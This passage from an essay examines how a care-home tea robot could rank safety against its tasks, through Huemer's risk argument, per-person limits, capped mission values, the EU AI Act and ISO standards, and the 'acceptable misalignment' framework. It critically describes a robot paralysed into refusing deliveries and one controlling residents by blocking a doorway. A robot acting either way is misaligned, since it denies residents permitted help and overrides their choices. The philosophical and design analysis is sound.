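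Suppose the threshold is 5% and each skier has an independent 4% chance of being unaware. The marksman may then shoot either one. But the chance that at least one of them is unaware is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%, so the rule forbids shooting both. Judging each shot separately doesn't help much, because the rule would then allow two separate shots but forbid a single bullet that would hit both skiers.

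Tea deliveries have the same structure. If each one has a 0.01% chance of scalding someone, independently of the others, the chance of at least one scald in 1,000 deliveries is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

Although each delivery is well under a threshold of 0.1%, the series as a whole is far over it. A trolley is the equivalent of the single bullet. A robot that delivered 11 cups on one trolley, with the same risk per cup, would run a 0.11% risk in a single trip and break the rule, but it could carry the same cups one at a time without breaking it.

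Huemer calls the principle at stake "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If it is right to do A whether or not one does B, and right to do B whether or not one does A, then it should be right to do both. The principle doesn't apply when doing one action makes the other wrong. For example, someone defusing a bomb might be able to cut either of two wires safely but not both, because the first cut changes what the second will do. But one cup of tea doesn't make the next one more dangerous, so the principle applies to the robot.

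The designer could apply the threshold to the whole series of deliveries. Huemer rejects a similar approach using the example of a jury. If jurors' past verdicts counted, a jury that had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need to be 99% sure to convict in its next trial, while another jury would need to be only 95% sure. The tea robot would use up a 0.1% risk allowance on its eleventh delivery, during its first day of work. The care home could then replace it with an identical robot and continue the deliveries without making anyone safer.

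This is more damaging to a moral theory than to a safety requirement. A speed limit of 30 km/h doesn't have to mark the exact point at which driving becomes wrong, and a care home can likewise choose a figure, publish it and change it later. But the home must state what the figure applies to. A limit on the risk per trip doesn't limit the number of trips, so whoever decides how much work to give the robot must also consider the expected number of injuries per year.

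Huemer proposes dropping lexical priority and giving each rule violation a finite weight *W*, so that a chance *p* of breaking the rule has the weight *p* × *W*. He notes that *W* can be very large, so that only extreme circumstances outweigh it. For a robot, this is the familiar weighted sum, which depends on accurate estimates of every risk and a limit on how much urgency a user can assign to a mission.

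### A limit for each person

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, defend thresholds by applying them to each individual, because on their view what matters is what each person is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to the 4% chance that the marksman kills him while he is unaware of the danger, and shooting the other skier as well does not change that chance.

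If the care home's 1,000 deliveries go equally to 50 residents, and each delivery endangers only the person who ordered it, each resident faces a total risk of about 0.2%. Under a limit of 0.5% per person, the robot can make all 1,000 deliveries, despite the 9.5% chance that it will scald somebody.

The drawback of this reply is that the number of people at risk no longer matters. Huemer imagines a soldier whose options for ending a war include shooting one person who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian and having a computer destroy one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. If the limit is 10% per person, the rule forbids the shot but permits destroying a city. By the same reasoning, a plan certain to scald one of 250 residents, picked at random, would meet the 0.5% limit because each resident's risk is only 0.4%, while a plan that exposed just one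 resident to a 0.6% risk would not.

The original problem also recurs when the same person faces repeated risks. If Mrs Jones has one cup a day, her total risk passes 0.5% on day 51. Although Lee-Stronach (2018) defends absolutist theories in his doctoral thesis, *Morality Under Risk*, he finds this defence unsatisfactory. He points out that it works only if groups have no rights of their own and people owe their duties to particular individuals rather than to whoever happens to get hurt. He compares adding further commitments of this kind to playing Whack-A-Mole.

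A limit per person is still useful because it stops a robot from sending all its risky trips through the same wing, but it can't replace a limit on the expected total.

### A ceiling on the value of missions

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, defend absolute priorities using ordinary expected utility theory. They cap the combined value of lesser goods and set the higher value above that cap. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saving lives is worth at most 100 points, however many lives are saved, and killing an innocent person is worth −1,000 points. No number of rescues can then justify an action that is certain to kill an innocent person, but enough rescues can justify an action that carries up to a 10% risk of doing so.

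If tea can never be worth more than 30 points and the penalty for a scald is 1,000, the robot will never knowingly scald anyone or accept a risk of scalding above 3%. Raising the penalty to 30,000 points lowers that limit to 0.1%.

Lazar and Lee-Stronach thereby give up the strict ranking of risks. Lee-Stronach's thesis explains that the method forbids trade-offs between higher and lower values but allows trade-offs between *prospects* of them. A scald that is certain to happen always outweighs tea, but a remote chance of one may not. This is probably close to what most people mean by "safety comes first". In practice, it amounts to a weighted sum with a capped mission value.

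Under the ceiling, each cup has to be worth less than the one before, because enough cups of equal value would exceed any ceiling. Suppose the first cup of the day is worth 15 points, the second 7.5, and so on, so that the total never reaches 30. With a scald at 1,000 points, route B's risk subtracts 0.1 points per trip. The robot delivers the eighth cup, which is worth about 0.12 points, but not the ninth, which is worth about 0.06. If 20 people in a home each order a cup that day, the last 12 get nothing. Martin Smith objects to bounded values because they place a different value on the wellbeing of different people.

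If the count restarted with every trip, everyone would get their tea, but the ceiling would not limit a year's deliveries as a whole. Lee-Stronach illustrates the choice with a donor who has given $1,000 to a charity that cures headaches and then receives another $1,000. If the headaches already cured still count, curing more is worth very little, and the money should go to a charity with a 1% chance of saving a life. If they don't count, it should go to curing headaches again. He accepts that the method needs a principled way to decide whether to judge actions one at a time or as a series. This is the same problem that the two skiers raised, but for benefits instead of risks.

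### Risks too small to count

Lee-Stronach's thesis also defends a version that keeps the strict ranking but ignores sufficiently small probabilities. He argues that real agents make mistakes with tiny probabilities and do better by ignoring them. He admits that this justification might not apply to a more capable agent. The same would be true of robots, so a robot with a better risk model would lose its reason to ignore the 0.01% risk on route B and would go back to waiting.

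Martin Smith proposes a different test for negligible risks, based on how *abnormal* an event would be rather than how improbable it is. A scald that required the brakes, the distance sensor and the lid of the cup to fail together would be abnormal, but one caused by a resident stepping out of a doorway would not, even if the two were equally rare. This fits the common intuition that a designer should answer for ordinary accidents before freak ones. However, abnormality would be hard to turn into a number for a planner, and freak accidents would still eventually happen in a home with enough robots.

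Stefánsson (2024) argues in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* that using ranked utilities to justify precaution has one of three unwelcome results: they permit cycles of choices, lead to paralysis, or attach extreme importance to the smallest possible difference in value. The waiting robot is an example of paralysis, and slack can produce a cycle. If the robot is offered the earlier routes two at a time, it prefers the 0.08% risk to the 0% risk and the 0.16% risk to the 0.08% risk, but it also prefers the 0% risk to the 0.16% risk.

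### When waiting does harm

In the tea example, the robot could always avoid harming anyone by doing nothing. Robots in care homes seldom have that option. A resident who goes without drinks may become dehydrated, faint and fall, and one who misses a dose of insulin may end up in hospital.

Martin Smith describes a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Three medicines would cure the disease, but they carry a 20%, 1% and 0.000001% chance of a fatal reaction, respectively. The doctor should give the third. If the designer of a medical robot gave death an infinite penalty, all three medicines would score minus infinity and the robot would have no basis for choosing between them. With a strict ranking that compares the probabilities of death, the robot would choose the third medicine, because every option threatens the same top-ranked value.

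This suggests a way out of the tea problem. Suppose a missed drink has a 0.05% chance of leading to a fall, and the safety need covers falls as well as scalds. Waiting then carries a 0.05% risk and route B only 0.01%, so the robot takes route B even under a strict ranking with no slack. In Rawls's terms, it restricts safety only for the sake of safety. But this result is fragile, because if the real chance of a fall is 0.005%, the robot goes back to waiting, and few care homes could tell those two figures apart.

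A need to prevent harm can become a reason to control people, as with the robot in Mrs Jones's doorway. Side constraints can help here. The designer could let the safety need cover harm from missed drinks and medicine, but forbid the robot to restrain residents, block their way or deceive them, no matter what harm that would prevent.

The argument from risk is also somewhat weaker against side constraints on the robot's own conduct. Huemer considers a similar defence of absolutism, in which the absolute rule covers only what a person intends. He replies that people may be unsure of their own intentions, but software can at least check whether a plan includes parking in a doorway. His second reply, that the rule may depend on a fact the agent does not know for certain, still applies. Whether holding a resident's arm is help or restraint depends on whether she agreed to it, which the robot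 can only estimate.

Residents also differ in how much risk they want to take. Mrs Jones may prefer hot tea in a china cup to lukewarm tea in a beaker with a lid, knowing she might spill it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Lara Buchak argues that someone deciding for another person should evaluate the effects on that person by that person's own attitude to risk. Luc Bovens argues that the decision-maker can reasonably be more cautious than the person would be. Buchak's view seems better suited to a competent adult in her own home. But Mrs Jones's preference covers only the risk to herself, and the man with the walking frame, whom the robot passes on the way to her room, has not agreed to any risk.

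Under *contractualism*, the right rules are those that nobody could reasonably reject, so it matters whether he could reasonably object. Contractualists disagree about whether to ask this before or after an accident. Beforehand, every resident can see that the tea service brings a drink each day in return for a very small risk. Afterward, one person has a burn and everyone else has had tea, which is hard to justify to the one who was burned. Sven Ove Hansson requires that the exposure be part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Lee-Stronach complains that Hansson does not explain what makes a risk part of such a system, but in a care home the test is fairly concrete. A resident who never orders tea but lives beside the kitchen would have most of the risk and none of the benefit, and the home could route the robot differently.

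### Residual risk in law and engineering

Engineers assume that some risk will remain after all protective measures are in place, and they call this *residual risk*. Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make sure that this risk is judged acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system overall. Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) explain in *Acceptable Misalignment* that this judgement covers both the system's intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse.

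The two levels of Article 9(5) are directly relevant to the skier problem. A robot might have ten hazards, such as scalds, falls and trapped fingers, each with a 0.01% chance of harm per trip. Each risk might be acceptable by itself while the combined risk, about 0.1%, is not. The Act treats this as an ordinary possibility that the provider has to check for, although philosophers call it a paradox when each part is permissible and the whole is not.

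The Act sets an order of precautions. Providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those they cannot eliminate, and also give users information and, where appropriate, training. Machinery engineers have long followed a similar sequence under ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety. They make the design safer first, then add guards and other protective devices, and use warnings last, so a manufacturer can't put a warning label on a robot instead of fixing its brakes.

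This approach changes the options before anyone ranks them, whereas the philosophical examples take the options as given. If a lid stops 99 spills in 100, route A's risk falls from 1% to 0.01%, the same as route B's without a lid. The robot can then deliver the tea in one minute instead of three. Cooler tea and a slower arm would lower the risk further. Trying a lid is therefore a better first step than setting the weights for routes A and B.

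Some standards are more specific to particular kinds of robot. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, applies to industrial robots and includes requirements for those that share a workspace with people. ISO 13482, from 2014, covers personal care robots, so it is more relevant to the care home. ISO has since worked on a revision that extends it to service robots in general. Manufacturers can use such standards to assess collisions, but the standards were not written to rank privacy against health. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that the research had been slow to adapt key safety standards to new technology. Most of the studies concerned physical safety, and fewer addressed standards or ethical questions.

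Someone must still decide how much risk is acceptable. Van Lier and colleagues point out that the AI Act requires this judgement but does not fully specify the principles for making it. Under the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards institute, organisations should document residual risk and compare it with a stated tolerance, but the framework leaves that tolerance to organisations, regulators and the norms of each sector.

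### Acceptable misalignment

Van Lier and colleagues try to fill that gap. Their paper comes from PILLAR-Robots, the project behind the purpose framework, and Richard Duro worked on both the paper and the framework, so it is partly a comment on the idea of building values in as needs. They argue that no robot's behaviour will match human values completely. The people who choose the values may not represent everyone, the values may conflict or change, and engineers may fail to encode them in full. Even a robot that matches them closely could learn one thing that nobody would accept. They conclude that designers should not only maximise alignment but also work out when the remaining misalignment is acceptable.

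Their comparison is a playground. Children will fall, whatever the builder does, but the builder can keep the climbing frame low, put soft ground under it and remove sharp edges. The residual risk is acceptable, on their account, if it meets three conditions:

- It is *limited*. There are credible limits to the harm, taking into account its likelihood and severity, how many people it could affect, how vulnerable they are, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it.
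- It is *justified*. People can defend it publicly, including who bears the risk, who had the power to accept it and who can get protection or compensation.
- Its assessment is *modifiable*. People can revise the judgement when circumstances change, as they have had to do for playground equipment that now gets hot enough to burn children.

Acceptance by a care home's management, or even by most of its residents, does not by itself satisfy the second condition, because they might accept a robot when they lack information or have no realistic alternative. Van Lier and colleagues, following the philosopher Behnam Taebi, distinguish this social acceptance from ethical acceptability.

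To meet the conditions, the researchers would introduce robots in four stages. Developers first make the robot reliable and its abilities obvious, for example by removing eyes that cannot see. A group of experts then decides whether it suits a given setting and can reject it, approve it or demand changes. Next, the robot works in an organisation, such as a hospital or a museum, where staff gradually widen its role and rule out unwanted behaviour. Private users may have one only after these three stages, and it may learn only within the limits set during them. The researchers compare the last stage to pet ownership, with licences for the more difficult animals and an agency that can take a dangerous one away.

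The early stages of this process do not give safety strict priority. Van Lier and colleagues want risk reduced as far as "reasonably" possible, and deciding that a further precaution would be unreasonable means weighing safety against something else. They also allow the experts to consider how valuable the robot's work is to society, so a robot that brings insulin could be accepted with a risk that would disqualify one that brings tea. A strict ranking was supposed to rule out such trade-offs between safety and the mission, but people still make them, although now openly and in advance.

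Their claim that a low probability does not make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable sounds absolute, and Huemer's argument applies to it too. A robot that moves among frail people always has some chance of causing a fatal fall, so if no probability is low enough, no care home can have one. More plausibly, they mean that a low probability isn't sufficient by itself, and that the home must also show why the risk is worth taking and what it did to reduce it.

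Once the robot is at work, safety can still come before every mission. The experts might approve a risk limit of 0.1% per trip and a top speed near residents, and a safety filter could then hold the robot to both. People would make the trade-off between safety and usefulness when they approve the robot, and neither the robot nor a resident who urgently wants tea could change it during a delivery. Van Lier and colleagues do not describe safety's priority this way, and their framework does not require hard limits, so a designer would have to add them.

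Nobody has yet tried the framework on a robot. It gives no figures for any of the three conditions, and van Lier and colleagues leave open who would oversee the stages. In the third stage, they want trial and error to happen in organisations because staff there can supervise it, but in a nursing home the people exposed to the errors would be residents, some of whom cannot give informed consent. A museum would be a better place to start under the framework's second condition.

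The third condition is the easiest to put into practice, because a home can compare its accident book with its estimate. At 20 deliveries a day and a 0.01% risk, it should expect 0.4 scalds in 200 days. If it has had three, the estimate is probably wrong, because the chance of three or more would be about 0.8% if the estimate were right. The home should then stop using the robot for hot drinks until someone finds the cause. A clean record is much weaker evidence. To be 95% confident that the risk is no higher than 0.01%, the home would need about 30,000 deliveries without a scald, which would take just over four years. Fifty homes that pooled their records could do it in a month.
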